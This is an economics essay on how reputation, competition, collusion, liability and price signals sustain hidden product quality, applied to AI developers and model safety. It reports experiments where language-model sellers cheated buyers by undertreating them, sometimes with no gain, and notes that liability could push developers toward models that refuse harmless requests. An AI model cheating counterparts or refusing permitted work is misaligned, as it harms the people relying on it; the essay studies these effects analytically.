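Competing firms need a price above cost to have a reason not to cut quality that buyers can't observe. Economists usually explain why firms don't undercut that price by assuming that buyers distrust any firm that charges less. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, argues that rational buyers should sometimes trust the cheaper firm.

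Kranton's model has at least two firms, and every buyer learns each firm's quality at the end of the period, so φ is 1. Firms set prices, buyers choose among them, and firms then decide what to supply. A firm's share of the market can vary by chance. In the notation used here, the quality-assuring price is

p* = c + r · (b/a) · s,

where a is the firm's average share of the market and b is the largest share it might have in any period. A firm is most tempted to cheat when it happens to have far more customers than usual, because it saves s on all of them now and can expect fewer later. If shares never vary, b/a is 1 and the price in the running example is the familiar 14.4. If chance could give any one of n equal firms the whole market for a period, b/a is n and the price is 14 + 0.4n. That is 15.6 with four firms and 18 with ten. With more than fifteen, it is over 20 and nobody buys the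 safe version.

The current price does not appear in the formula because cheating saves 4 a unit at any price. A firm could therefore cut its price for one period, win customers from its rivals and still have an incentive to supply the safe version, provided it then returns to the old price with more customers than before.

Suppose four firms share 100 buyers equally at a price of 14.4, and each earns 10 a period. If one cuts its price to 14.1 for a single period, it attracts ten more buyers but earns only 3.5, giving up 6.5. If all ten stay when the price goes back up, the firm earns an extra 4 in every later period, which is worth 40. Its promise of quality is also credible. Cheating 35 customers would save 140, but the firm would lose future profits of 14 a period, which are also worth 140, so it has no reason to cheat.

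Now suppose that only two of the ten stay. The price cut would still pay, because two extra customers are worth 8 and the firm gives up 6.5. But the firm would have 35 customers now and only 27 later, whose future business is worth 108, so it would do better to cheat all 35 by supplying the basic version. Buyers can work this out, so they don't come. Kranton's result therefore requires that the price cut raise the firm's share enough, now and later, to make up for the lost revenue, and that it not leave the firm with an unusually large number of temporary customers.

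If both conditions hold, no price keeps every firm supplying high quality in every period. At the quality-assuring price or any higher one, each firm gains by undercutting the others, and at any lower price each firm gains by cheating. Two firms are enough for this to happen, but a monopolist does not face the problem because it has no rival's customers to win.

Earlier models assumed that firms could not gain by undercutting the going price. Klein and Leffler's firms could already sell all they wanted at that price. In Shapiro's model, buyers expect a new firm that charges less to sell the minimum quality, and Shapiro acknowledged that this expectation was not fully rational.

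Price cuts are more tempting when buyers rarely discover hidden quality, because the higher premium needed to deter a firm from lowering quality also makes its rivals' customers more valuable. If φ is 0.1, the quality-assuring price is 18 and each customer is worth 4 a period. If the firm in the example cut its price to 16 for one period, its profit in that period would fall from 100 to 70, but it would gain ten customers worth 400 in total.

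Kranton assumes that firms never react to each other's past prices. If they did, a firm that cut its price could expect the others to retaliate, and the quality-assuring price could survive. Industry associations can also sustain that price by restricting entry or banning price competition.

### Guilds, opticians and airlines

Some historical evidence supports this. Medieval craft guilds inspected members' work, and some of their rules covered faults that buyers could hardly notice, such as too much lead in German pewter. They also kept output down by limiting the number of apprentices and forbidding members to work after nightfall. Kranton reports that guilds in Fez displayed defective goods with the maker's name attached. When members of rival European guilds competed to make the same product, customers complained of shoddy work.

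Guilds combined inspection with restricted competition, so we can't tell from their record which of the two protected quality. Members also profited from the restrictions whether or not quality improved. The same problem arises with the American Medical Association. Its entry requirements drove out untrained practitioners, and physicians' average real income more than doubled in the early twentieth century. The standard of care may have risen mainly because the untrained practitioners were gone, not because physicians earned more.

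Modern studies are few and have mixed results. Kranton cites Kwoka (1984), who found that advertising lowered the price and quality of American optometrists' services, and Rose (1990), who found that more profitable American airlines were safer, especially among small carriers. McMaster (1995) found that quality suffered when British health authorities put some services out to competitive tender. But Domberger and Sherr (1989) found that competition made routine legal services in Britain cheaper and left clients more satisfied.

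The airline result is the most relevant to safety, but profit may not be the cause of safe flights, since good management could produce both. The legal result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a client knows whether a solicitor was prompt and polite but may not know whether the contract the solicitor drew up will hold in court.

### Competition lowers both kinds of profit

In Kranton's model, a firm that cheats earns nothing afterwards, however many rivals it has. Competition can therefore reduce what an honest firm has to lose, but it cannot lower what a firm earns after it is caught cheating. Bar-Isaac drops this assumption and finds that a moderate amount of competition can help sustain high quality.

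In Bar-Isaac's model, one firm chooses its quality each period, and n rivals always supply high quality. All the firms' products are partial substitutes, and each firm decides how much to sell. Buyers learn the first firm's quality after purchase, and once it has sold low quality, they expect it to keep doing so. It can stay in business, but at a lower price.

In one example, high quality is worth 0.8 on the model's scale and low quality 0.77, high quality costs an extra 0.02 a unit, and the firm counts profit in the next period as worth about half as much as profit today. It then supplies high quality only if it has between 3 and 23 rivals. Bar-Isaac's formulas give these profits, scaled up by 100,000:

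| Rivals | Profit per period with a good name | Profit per period after losing it | Gain from cheating once | Present value of the profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,415 | 3,215 | 212 | 208 |
| 10 | 627 | 534 | 93 | 97 |
| 30 | 106 | 69 | 40 | 39 |

With two rivals, a firm that loses its reputation keeps about 94% of its profit, so it has little to lose. With ten rivals it keeps 85%, and with thirty 65%. The loss grows relative to profit as rivals enter, because buyers have more good alternatives. But the gain from cheating also grows relative to profit, and with thirty rivals it again exceeds the loss. With enough rivals the firm always cheats, because the value of a reputation shrinks towards zero and the saving from one period of cheating does not.

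The differences in the last two columns are very small, and Bar-Isaac chose the numbers to make a point. The example shows that the effect can rise and then fall, but it is little evidence of how often it does. Other values give stranger patterns. In another of the examples, the firm goes from honest to dishonest, back to honest and then to dishonest again as products become closer substitutes.

Such a firm may even want more competition. In one case, it cannot persuade buyers that it will supply high quality when it has three rivals, but it can with four, and it earns more. It would therefore gain by helping a competitor enter, for instance by licensing its technology. But the model takes the number of firms as given and rules out collusion. Rivals may also be less reliable than the main version assumes. When Bar-Isaac lets every firm choose its quality, the pattern can still occur, but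 his examples of it include a small extra reward for high quality, such as pride in the product.

### How tacit collusion can support quality

Collusion can help sustain high quality because it keeps the profits of honest firms high. In *Product quality, reputation, and market structure*, Dana and Fong (2011) study firms that repeatedly choose price and quality together, while buyers learn the quality only after using the product. They find that an oligopoly can sustain high quality in cases where a monopoly and a competitive market can supply only low quality. The quality that firms can sustain follows an inverted U as the market moves from monopoly to competition.

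In Dana and Fong's model, an oligopolist that supplied bad quality would lose its reputation and end the tacit understanding that keeps prices high. The firms never make an agreement, but each keeps its price up because it expects the others to start a price war if it does not. Monte, Riahi and Robalino (2019), in *Collusion and turnover in experience goods markets*, explain that the firms in this model react to any instance of bad quality by supplying low quality and selling it at cost. They also report that high quality survives over the widest range of discount rates when there are exactly two firms.

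The running example shows why a monopolist can't do the same. Suppose two firms sell the safe version at 25 and, if either is caught cheating, both sell the basic version at 10 from then on. Each earns 11 a unit while honest and nothing once the price falls to 10, so both stay honest if φ is at least 0.036. A monopolist stays honest only if φ is at least 0.067, because it has no rival to start a price war and can go on selling the basic version at 15. If φ is 0.05, two colluding firms supply the safe version but a monopolist does not.

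The understanding to charge 25 is harder to keep when there are more firms. If one of n firms slightly undercuts the others, sells everybody the basic version and is believed when it promises safety, it earns 15 per buyer in the market once and nothing afterwards. If it keeps charging 25, it earns 11/n per buyer in the market in every period. At r = 0.1 those profits, including today's, are worth 121/n, which is more than 15 with up to eight firms. The limit falls to three firms at r = 0.3 and to two at r = 0.375, the rate for a firm with a 20% chance of losing its market in each period. Suspicious buyers would make collusion easier, because they would expect the undercutting to start a price war and would refuse to pay nearly 25 to a firm with no future profits to protect.

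Beyond the limit, prices fall and the required φ is at least 0.067, as in the third row of the earlier table. The example therefore also produces an upside-down U, but only if nobody outside the group sells the basic version at cost. If someone does, the colluding firms can't charge more than 20, exposure costs them 6 a unit, and they need the same φ of 0.067 as the monopolist.

The price war that Dana and Fong rely on would work poorly if good firms sometimes made bad products by accident, because every firm would eventually have a bad batch and set off the war. In Monte and colleagues' model, buyers impose a milder punishment. They buy from one firm until it has delivered bad quality a certain number of times, then switch to the other. The threat of a price war remains, to stop the waiting firm from cutting its price.

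In one of their examples, a good product is worth 1 and a bad one nothing, and effort raises the chance of a good product from one quarter to three quarters. If effort costs 0.35 a period, value minus cost is 0.40 with effort and 0.25 without it. Buyers can't observe effort, so a monopolist will make it only if each bad product costs it at least 0.7 in future profit. Even with effort, it has a bad product a quarter of the time, so it would lose an average of 0.175 a period this way. That would leave 0.225, less than the 0.25 it can earn without effort, so it makes no effort.

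With two patient firms, buyers can punish one by switching to the other. This moves profit between the firms without reducing the total, so the pair can create the full 0.40 in every period. Punishing a monopolist has to reduce the total, because no other firm can receive the profit it loses.

Rob and Sekiguchi (2004), in *Reputation and Turnover*, show that buyers can discipline two firms in a similar way without price collusion. Quality in their model is partly luck, and buyers switch to the rival if last period's quality fell below a level they tolerate. In a suitable market, both the firm that buyers trust and its owners have something to protect. Stricter buyers do not always get better products, because a firm may fail a very strict standard so often that extra effort barely improves its chance of passing. In one laboratory comparison, *Price competition and reputation in markets for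 experience goods*, markets with four sellers had lower prices and higher quality than monopolies.

### Free entry and the size of firms

Joseph Stiglitz's old objection to reputation is that free entry should compete away any premium for quality. Kranton's example of a price-cutting firm is a version of this objection. Fedele and Tedeschi (2014), in *Reputation and Competition in a Hidden Action Model*, find an equilibrium in which firms profitably supply more than the minimum quality, even though anyone may enter, firms do not collude, and buyers consider current prices.

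They get a different result from Kranton because their buyers judge each offer by whether a firm would have reason to honour it if the terms stayed the same. A firm that charges less than the quality-assuring price fails this test and loses customers. Kranton's buyers expect the firm to raise its price again once it has more customers to protect, so they accept the discount. Real buyers of most products know too little about a seller's plans to be sure whether a discount is temporary.

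Buyers in Fedele and Tedeschi's model also share a convention about the lowest acceptable quality above the legal minimum. Each buyer avoids any firm that offers less because they expect everyone else to avoid it too, and a firm with no customers has no reputation to protect. Entry therefore stops before quality falls below the accepted level. In one simulation, six firms enter and a seventh would push quality below that level. They point out that this is only one possible equilibrium. Different beliefs would support a different level of quality, and in a market for a new product the convention may not exist.

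In this model, the effect of entry on quality depends on whether cheating is easier to detect at large firms or small ones. If news about large firms spreads faster, as it may when journalists and analysts follow them more closely, φ rises with market share, and each new entrant lowers the quality that firms can credibly promise. If small firms are easier to catch, entry raises quality and nothing limits the number of firms.

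When accidents are rare, a larger firm is probably easier to catch cheating. Suppose an unsafe product sold as safe harms one buyer in a million in each period, any accident exposes its seller, and the market has a million buyers. A firm serving all of them would have a 63% chance of exposure in each period, and a firm serving a tenth would have a 9.5% chance. At r = 0.1 and a price of 20, the safe version survives if the probability of exposure, φ, is at least 0.067, so the market can support up to 14 firms of equal size. At r = 0.3 it can support only four. This is a reason to prefer fewer firms that is unrelated to price, but it depends on someone recognising a single accident as evidence of cheating.

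### When buyers cannot tell firms apart

The models so far have assumed that buyers know which firm sold them each product. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2010), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, consider products such as apples and tomatoes that are sold without the grower's name. Buyers learn from experience how good the average tomato is and pay accordingly, so all the growers share one reputation.

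As in Akerlof's market, the reward for better quality goes to the whole group. With n equal firms, the one that improves its product receives only 1/n of the reward, so it stops improving when

(value to buyers of a little more quality) / n = (cost of a little more quality).

In the earlier example, buyers value quality q at 10q, and a product of that quality costs q²/2 to make. A monopolist chooses a quality of 10, two firms choose 5 each, and five firms choose 2 each. In the running example with n firms, switching from the basic version to the safe one raises a firm's price by 10/n and its cost by 4. Switching is profitable with two firms, where the price rises by 5, but not with three, where it rises by 3.33.

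A monopolist in this model supplies the socially optimal quality if extra quality is worth the same to the marginal buyer as to everyone else, but it sells too little. Going from one firm to two lowers quality, but the gain from extra output probably outweighs the harm from worse products. Later entrants may do more harm than good. McQuade and colleagues add that a minimum standard can raise both quality and output when several firms share a reputation. The US Department of Justice opposed such a standard for Michigan tart cherries, fearing that growers would use it to restrict supply. McQuade and colleagues show that this fear is justified if buyers do not care about quality, but misplaced in many cases where they do.

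Better labels help even if they don't identify the firm. If buyers know which country a product comes from, each exporter shares its reputation with fewer others, so quality, profits and buyers' gains all rise. Countries with many exporters sell worse products at lower prices. A country that imposes a standard on its own exporters raises their profits at the expense of unregulated exporters elsewhere.

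*The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) compares two firms that sell under a common brand with two that use their own brands, and argues that the common brand can have advantages when buyers cannot see what firms invest in quality. McQuade and colleagues' model has only one period, so it leaves out any effect that a shared name might have on a firm's temptation to rely on a good reputation instead of investing in quality.

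### A handful of AI developers

A few companies develop the most capable AI models, so the market looks like the oligopoly in which Dana and Fong expect high quality to be easiest to sustain. It also fits some of their assumptions, since customers buy repeatedly, developers keep competing with the same rivals, and published prices are easy to compare.

The assumption that buyers learn quality after use fits everyday reliability far better than it fits hidden goals or rare catastrophic behaviour. In the running example, collusion lowers the minimum φ, the chance that a fault comes to light in each period, at which firms supply the safe version from 0.067 to 0.036. This changes what firms supply only if the true φ lies between those values. At r = 0.1, a monopolist and two colluding firms would all supply the safe version if φ is 30%, but none of them would if φ is 1%.

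In Dana and Fong's model, high quality also depends on high prices, which AI developers may be unable to sustain for several reasons. Large customers negotiate discounts that rivals can't see. Developers that expect to soon win or lose a race care less about a future price war. Open-weight models limit what other developers can charge, because anyone can run a fairly capable one for roughly the cost of the computing, much as outside sellers of the basic version limit prices in the example.

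Developers also compete by making their models more capable, and an understanding about prices would not stop that. If two firms charge 25 but each has to spend 7 a unit on its next model to keep its customers, an honest firm earns 4 a unit instead of 11, and the φ needed rises from 0.036 to 0.1. Most of the 11 then goes into the next model, so a firm has less profit to lose if it is exposed.

Kranton's price cut looks plausible for AI when customers build software around one model. Some customers who come for a low introductory price will stay after it ends, and their later payments make up for the discount and give the developer a reason to be honest with them. Where customers can switch models by changing a line of code, a discount attracts people who will leave again, so they should suspect that the developer is spending less on safety while they are there. But easy switching also lets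 them punish a developer whose faults come to light, as customers do in Monte and colleagues' model.

Another reason punishment by switching suits AI better than a price war is that developers do not fully control how their models behave. Even a careful developer will have incidents, so customers who abandoned every developer after its first incident would soon have none left. They need some idea of how many incidents to expect from a careful developer. Published tests give them a basis for comparison on cheating in everyday tasks, but rare harms are harder to judge because even a careless developer may have no incidents for years.

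Shared reputation is a problem wherever customers don't know which model they are using. A patient who gets bad advice from a hospital's chatbot may blame the hospital or "AI" in general, and the developer may lose very little. If three developers shared the loss of confidence equally, each would bear a third of the damage it caused, and the safe version would not be worth supplying in the running example. A rule that apps must name the underlying model would help, as a country-of-origin label does, provided that someone also reported the failures to customers.

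Collusion would be hard to defend as a safety measure. A professional society of American engineers once forbade its members to submit competitive bids, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe construction. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that only effects on competition counted. Judging by Kranton's model, the engineers may have had a point about incentives, but the model does not show that high prices would have made their buildings safer. Higher prices would also take most of the gain from buyers. At a price of 25, the firms in the running example keep the whole 11 that the safe version creates.

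Tacit collusion may also make cheating harder to discover. Rival developers have the staff and computing power to find faults in one another's models, so they are well placed to raise φ. But in Dana and Fong's model, bad quality at one firm sets off a price war that hurts every firm, so a firm that found a fault in its rival's product would do better to keep quiet. If customers instead responded to bad quality by switching to the rival, a firm would gain customers by reporting the fault.

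## Experiments on reputation, competition and liability in credence markets

Theories of hidden quality disagree mostly about how buyers behave, for example whether they leave a seller who has cheated them or follow the lowest price. Economists can test this in laboratory markets, where the experimenter controls what buyers find out and how sellers may cheat. Dulleck and colleagues published the first large experiment on credence goods in 2011, with 936 students playing buyers and sellers. It covered the kind of credence good that mechanics and doctors sell, where buyers don't know what they need.

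### The game and the predictions

In each round, a buyer has either a major or a minor problem, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. The major treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem. The minor treatment costs 2 and solves only the minor one. The buyer gets 10 if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, and has to pay either way. The seller posts a price for each treatment before the buyer decides whether to trade, and anybody who doesn't trade gets 1.6. The students played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers, and earned 14 euros on average.

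The experimenters switched four features of the market on and off, which gave 16 versions of the game. Under liability, a seller had to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, a seller had to charge the price of the treatment provided. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers and knew their own past dealings with them, but not other buyers'. With competition, buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose a seller, and without it the computer paired buyers and sellers at random.

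If everybody is selfish and expects the others to be, a seller with no restrictions gives every buyer the minor treatment and charges the higher price. The minor treatment solves the problem half the time, so it is worth 5 on average, and buyers stay out unless the price is 3 or less. At a price of 3 the seller earns only 1, less than the 1.6 it gets for not trading, so the market shuts down. Liability should restore trade, because buyers who are sure of a cure will pay up to 8 and the right treatment costs the seller 4 on average.

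Verifiability should work just as well, but for a different reason. A seller who posts prices of 6 and 10 earns 4 on either treatment and so gains nothing by supplying the wrong one. Buyers who know the costs can see this and trust the seller.

Reputation alone should change nothing. Everyone knows that the 16th round is the last, so sellers have no reason to protect their reputation in that round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Competition should bring buyers back even without protection, since a seller who can serve several of them is willing to charge 3. But those buyers would get only the minor treatment, and the market would achieve less than a seventh of the possible gains.

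### What the students did

The table gives the main results in percent. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain from trade that buyers and sellers achieved, measured against everyone staying out. Undertreatment is the share of buyers with a major problem who received the minor treatment. Liability rules out undertreatment.

| Protection | Measure | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
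|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trade | 45 | 63 | 73 | 85 |
| | Undertreatment | 53 | 56 | 73 | 64 |
| | Efficiency | 18 | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| Verifiability | Trade | 50 | 60 | 88 | 93 |
| | Undertreatment | 60 | 38 | 53 | 36 |
| | Efficiency | 16 | 30 | 34 | 46 |
| Liability | Trade | 82 | 76 | 99 | 98 |
| | Efficiency | 84 | 72 | 92 | 96 |
| Liability and verifiability | Trade | 82 | 76 | 98 | 99 |
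| | Efficiency | 81 | 71 | 88 | 93 |

Liability made by far the largest difference. In markets without reputation or competition, it raised trade from 45% to 82% and efficiency from 18% to 84%. Buyers paid more with liability, 7.77 on average instead of 7.08, but they also earned more, 2.12 a round instead of 1.00. Without liability, they earned less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out of the market.

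The market without protection did better than the theory predicted, because some sellers were honest at their own expense. About 27% of sellers gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and roughly as many always supplied the minor treatment.

Verifiability hardly helped because only about 4% of the posted price pairs gave sellers equal profit on both treatments. The most common pair, 6 and 8, splits the gains equally if the seller is honest, but it earns the seller 4 on the minor treatment and only 2 on the major one. Sellers responded to these differences in profit. In an earlier version of the paper, Dulleck and colleagues report that undertreatment was 100% when both treatments were priced at 8 and zero when the prices were 4 and 8.

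Even then, sellers who charged 4 and 8 gave the major treatment to 38% of the buyers who needed only the minor one. The seller earned 2 either way, but the unnecessary treatment cut the buyer's gain from 6 to 2. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers disliked earning less than their customers.

Reputation mainly helped sellers. In the unprotected market it raised trade from 45% to 63% and lowered overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same. Sellers' average profit rose from 2.69 to 3.21, while buyers' profit was 0.75 with reputation and 1.00 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dulleck and colleagues think being able to recognise sellers may have made buyers too trusting.

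In the markets without liability, reputation or competition, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a successful treatment, compared with 32% after undertreatment. Buyers still learned slowly, because a buyer with a minor problem could not tell an honest seller from one who gave everybody the minor treatment.

Competition lowered the average price in the unprotected market from 7.08 to 5.35 and raised trade to 73%, but efficiency did not improve because the average trade was worth less. A trade with the right treatment creates 6 on average, which is 2.8 more than the pair would get by staying out. When a seller undertreats a buyer with a major problem, the trade loses 2 instead of creating 4. Without competition, the undertreatment rate was 53%, and the average trade gained about 1.2 over staying out. With competition, the rate was 73% and the gain was only about 0.6. The rise in undertreatment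 was not statistically significant, so this is better evidence that competition failed to improve treatment than that it made treatment worse.

With liability, competition worked much as it does in textbook models. Buyers' average profit rose from 2.12 to 4.56. Sellers' profit fell from 3.44 to 1.23, and they would have earned more by staying out of the market.

### Experiments where buyers always find out

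Reputation and competition have worked better in experiments on experience goods. In *Competition fosters trust*, Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012) studied a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour or abuse that trust. When players were anonymous, they rarely trusted and had little reason to. When the trusted players could build a reputation, efficiency quadrupled but reached only a third of the maximum. Showing everybody's complete history did not improve on this. Competition, together with a little information about past conduct, almost eliminated the trust problem.

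Dulleck and colleagues point out that this game is a special case of theirs in which every buyer needs the major treatment, so a buyer who receives the minor one always knows it. In the credence version, a seller who gives everybody the minor treatment disappoints only half of them, so the chance that a sale exposes the seller falls from 1 to 0.5. Dulleck and colleagues suggest this is one reason reputation was less effective in their markets.

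Price competition can also weaken reputation when buyers learn the quality after buying. *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* compares markets where sellers set prices with markets where the experimenter fixes them. In both, buyers gained from having several sellers, but efficiency was lower when sellers competed on price, because buyers gave too little weight to sellers' records. Buyers in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment also looked mostly at prices. When they could choose a seller in the unprotected market, 68% of those who traded chose one with the lowest price for the major treatment.

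Huck, Ruchala and Tyran tested a regulated price between the price competing sellers would charge and the monopoly price. Trade and quality were highest when several sellers competed at this regulated price. This fits both the idea that sellers need some profit to protect and the idea that buyers look harder at quality when they have no prices to compare. The experiment does not establish which mattered more.

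### Fraud outside the laboratory

Researchers can measure fraud in real markets by sending out customers whose needs they know. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review several such studies. In Switzerland, Gottschalk and colleagues sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. Dentists did so more often when the patient appeared to have a low social and economic status. In another study, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour and 11% charged more than the correct fare for the distance driven. In India, insurance agents who earned commissions recommended a suitable policy as little as 5% of the time.

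The dentists and taxi drivers sold people more than they needed. This was less common in the laboratory, where overtreatment averaged no more than 19% in any of the 16 versions of the game. Dulleck and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference in medicine. Somebody other than the doctor often sets the fees, sometimes with a higher profit on the more expensive treatment. Insurers pay much of the bill, so patients have less reason to object. Diagnosis is also uncertain, and a doctor whom patients can sue for doing too little will tend to do too much. An AI developer facing liability could similarly release an overcautious model that refuses many harmless requests.

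### Language models as sellers and buyers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) repeated the game with language models and with people. Each market had four sellers and four buyers and lasted one round. Erlei first gave every role to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and ran 40 markets for each combination of rules and instructions. Erlei gave some sellers no aim and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the total payoff of buyer and seller.

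Every AI buyer bought when there was liability, and none bought in any market without it. Sellers that were given no aim or told to maximise their own payoff generally planned to cheat, and they charged too much for buyers who expected cheating. Telling sellers to be fair or to maximise the total payoff made them mostly honest when there was no protection, but buyers could not see these instructions and stayed away.

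Some instructions also had unexpected effects. Under verifiability, sellers with the fairness instruction still undertreated half the time. Under liability, sellers with the total-payoff instruction overcharged in 92% of cases, since a higher price moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total.

Markets between people did better without liability. About two thirds of human buyers traded with human sellers when they had no protection, and most sellers treated them honestly. When the sellers were AI models with instructions to maximise their own payoff, only 44% to 50% of human buyers traded. The players' total income was 61% of the maximum with human sellers and about 38% with AI sellers, while with liability both came to about 84%. (This measure does not subtract what players would get by staying out, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table.)

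In one version under verifiability, the AI sellers' instructions included examples of trades between people. The AI sellers copied the human habit of charging 4 and 8, which gives equal profit on both treatments. Buyers came to them as often as to human sellers, and the AI sellers gave every buyer the minor treatment, even though they gained nothing by cheating. Human sellers who set such prices are often honest, so buyers reasonably expected the same from the AI. The buyers earned less on average than they would have by staying out of the market.

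Erlei then let human sellers hand their decisions to the model and choose its aim. Most did so, and the two most popular aims were maximising total payoff and maximising the seller's own. When buyers could see the chosen aim, 80% traded without protection, compared with 66% when they could not. Income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum. The share of customers going to sellers whose AI maximised the seller's own payoff fell from 53% to 11%.

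These gains depended on buyers knowing which instruction the model had received, which the experimenter guaranteed. Buyers would have less reason to trust a company's own statement about its model. The instruction also only partly determines how a model behaves, as the undertreatment by "fair" sellers shows.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran similar markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, some lasting 16 rounds. As prices fell over the first few rounds, nearly all AI buyers entered the market. Sellers with no stated aim, or with a selfish one, kept cheating in almost every round. Buyers looked at how low prices were and ignored the profit a seller would make on each treatment.

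Letting buyers recognise sellers had no consistent effect on what the buyers earned. With selfish sellers, the four buyers together earned 55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise sellers and 160 when they could not. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. With sellers that had no stated aim, buyers earned 184 with recognition and 103 without. Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets for each condition, all with GPT-5.1, so the reversal may be due more to that model than to reputation. The models in both studies are also far behind the best ones now available, which may bargain or cheat differently.

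### How far this applies to AI safety

In all the credence experiments, sellers decide what each buyer needs. The safety of an AI model is a single quality that all its users share, and every buyer would prefer more of it at the same price. Students who could verify their treatment still did not know whether it was the right one, but a buyer of an AI model already knows that the safe version is better and only needs to find out which version the firm supplied. The poor result for verifiability therefore gives little reason to doubt that reliable tests of AI models would help. It is more relevant to a developer that both recommends monitoring and sells it.

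The results for reputation are more discouraging. In Dulleck and colleagues' experiment, reputation did not reduce undertreatment in the unprotected market, even though buyers learned after every round whether their treatment had been sufficient, and a seller who always undertreated disappointed half of them immediately. Users of an AI model learn much less about whether it has a hidden goal, and might see no sign of one for years. Greater trust would then harm them if it led them to rely on a model that was no safer than before.

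Two differences could make reputation work better for AI developers than it did for the students. A developer usually has no known last round, so trust need not unravel from the end. And because everyone uses the same model, one customer's bad experience is evidence for all the others, whereas a mechanic who cheats one customer may treat the next one well. A single user will almost certainly never encounter a very rare fault, but thousands who share their experiences have a better chance of noticing it. Huck, Lünser and Tyran found no benefit from showing buyers other people's experiences, but each of their buyers could detect cheating without help, and sharing should matter more when faults are rare.

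The honesty of the human sellers is harder to apply to companies. A student decides how to treat one person in the same laboratory, while a company decides how much to spend on safety for millions of customers, under pressure from investors and rivals. Erlei's results also suggest that handing such decisions to a model can remove whatever honesty people would have shown, unless somebody deliberately writes it in.

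Liability could in principle remove the need for buyers to observe safety, as a full warranty does, because the firm bears the cost of an unsafe product. In the running example, suppose the safe version's extra 10 of value comes entirely from avoided accidents. A firm would save 4 a unit by supplying the basic version but would expect to pay 10 in compensation, so it supplies the safe one.

But the liability rule in the experiments simply made undertreatment impossible, so they did not test liability as courts apply it. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that real liability is harder to impose, for the same reasons that limit warranties. A user who never learns that a model caused the harm will not win compensation. If victims in the example win less than 40% of the time, the firm expects to pay less than 4 a unit and does better with the basic version.

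Liability also depends on the firm being able to pay. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million accident that costs 10 million, the firm's future profits were worth only 600,000. If it has no other assets, its expected payment is 0.6 a unit, against a saving of 4. Even if victims always won in court, the firm would need at least 4 million for the threat of compensation to deter cheating. Compulsory insurance could provide the money, but the insurer would need some way of telling whether the firm had supplied the safe version.

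## Price and costly commitments as signals of safety

A careful firm that can't rely on courts or on its customers' experience may still be able to prove itself, by doing something a careless firm would not do. Michael Spence worked out the logic in 1973 for job applicants, who can show their ability by getting an education that less able people would find too hard. Suppose buyers assume that any firm taking some visible action sells the safe version. The action costs a safe firm K_S and a basic firm K_B, and being believed is worth G_S to a safe firm and G_B to a basic one. The action reveals quality if

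G_S ≥ K_S and G_B ≤ K_B.

A costly action signals safety if the safe firm gains by taking it and the basic firm does not, because buyers are then right to infer that a firm taking it is safe. This requires the action to cost the basic firm more than it costs the safe one, or bring it less. In the running example, suppose a monopolist has only one version, and buyers expect the basic one unless they see a reason not to. If buyers believe the version is safe, the price rises from 15 to 25, a gain of 10 a unit for either kind of firm. A party that costs either kind 8 a unit would be thrown by both, and one that costs 12 would be thrown by neither, so buyers could not use it to tell the two apart.

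### High prices and lost sales

A high price can meet this condition because it drives customers away. The basic version costs less to supply, so at the same price a firm selling it earns more per unit and loses more with each lost sale. Bagwell and Riordan's *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991) showed that a high price is therefore an efficient way to signal high quality.

At a price of 25, buyers who believe the product is safe gain nothing by buying it, so suppose that only a third buy. A basic firm that copied this price would earn 15 per sale to a third of buyers, or 5 per buyer in the market. It earns the same 5 by openly selling the basic version to everyone at 15, so it has no reason to copy. The safe firm earns 11 per sale to a third of buyers, or 3.67 per buyer in the market, which beats the 1 it would earn at a price of 15. Buyers can trust the price as a sign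 of safety, but two thirds of them buy nothing, and the market creates less value than if everyone had bought the basic version.

Baye and Harbaugh (2021) point out in *Good, Better, Best* that a high price deters a low-quality firm from copying it only if that firm earns more than the high-quality one, so no firm has a reason to create high quality. In the example, the safe firm earns 4 less on each sale than a basic firm copying it would, and copying can't bring in more than 5. Buyers can tell from the price which firms already have the safe version, but a firm deciding what to develop would choose the basic one.

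Informed buyers make it easier for a safe firm to signal its quality through price. If a fifth of buyers can see the quality, a basic firm charging 25 loses them all. About 42% of the others can then buy at that price without making it profitable for a basic firm to copy it. The safe firm sells to 53% of the market and earns 5.87 per buyer in the market, more than the basic firm's 5. Once two thirds of buyers are informed, the safe firm need not lose any sales. Bagwell and Riordan expect prices of good new products to start high and fall as more buyers learn about their quality. Few buyers ever learn a credence quality, so the price would have to stay high.

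In Baye and Harbaugh's solution, one firm sells both the safe and the basic version. If it swapped the two prices, its revenue would stay the same, but its costs would change by the difference in unit cost times the difference in sales. Suppose the safe version costs 4 more per unit to supply, and 70 buyers choose the cheaper product while 30 choose the more expensive one. Swapping the prices would mean supplying the safe version to 70 people instead of 30, which would cost the firm an extra 160. Buyers can therefore trust that the more expensive product is better, and the firm doesn't have to distort its prices. But this works only if one of the two products really is the safe version, and a firm that could choose in secret would sell the basic version at both prices.

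Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Imperfect Competition and Quality Signaling*, study several firms whose products differ in both quality and features that are a matter of taste. Each firm signals its quality through its price, which raises prices and softens competition. Low-quality firms always earn more than they would if buyers could see quality. High-quality firms do too, if buyers value the product enough and enough of the firms are high-quality. A monopolist would rather have buyers see quality than lose profit by signaling it, but an industry with a few competitors may be content for quality to stay hidden.

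### Who pays for accidents

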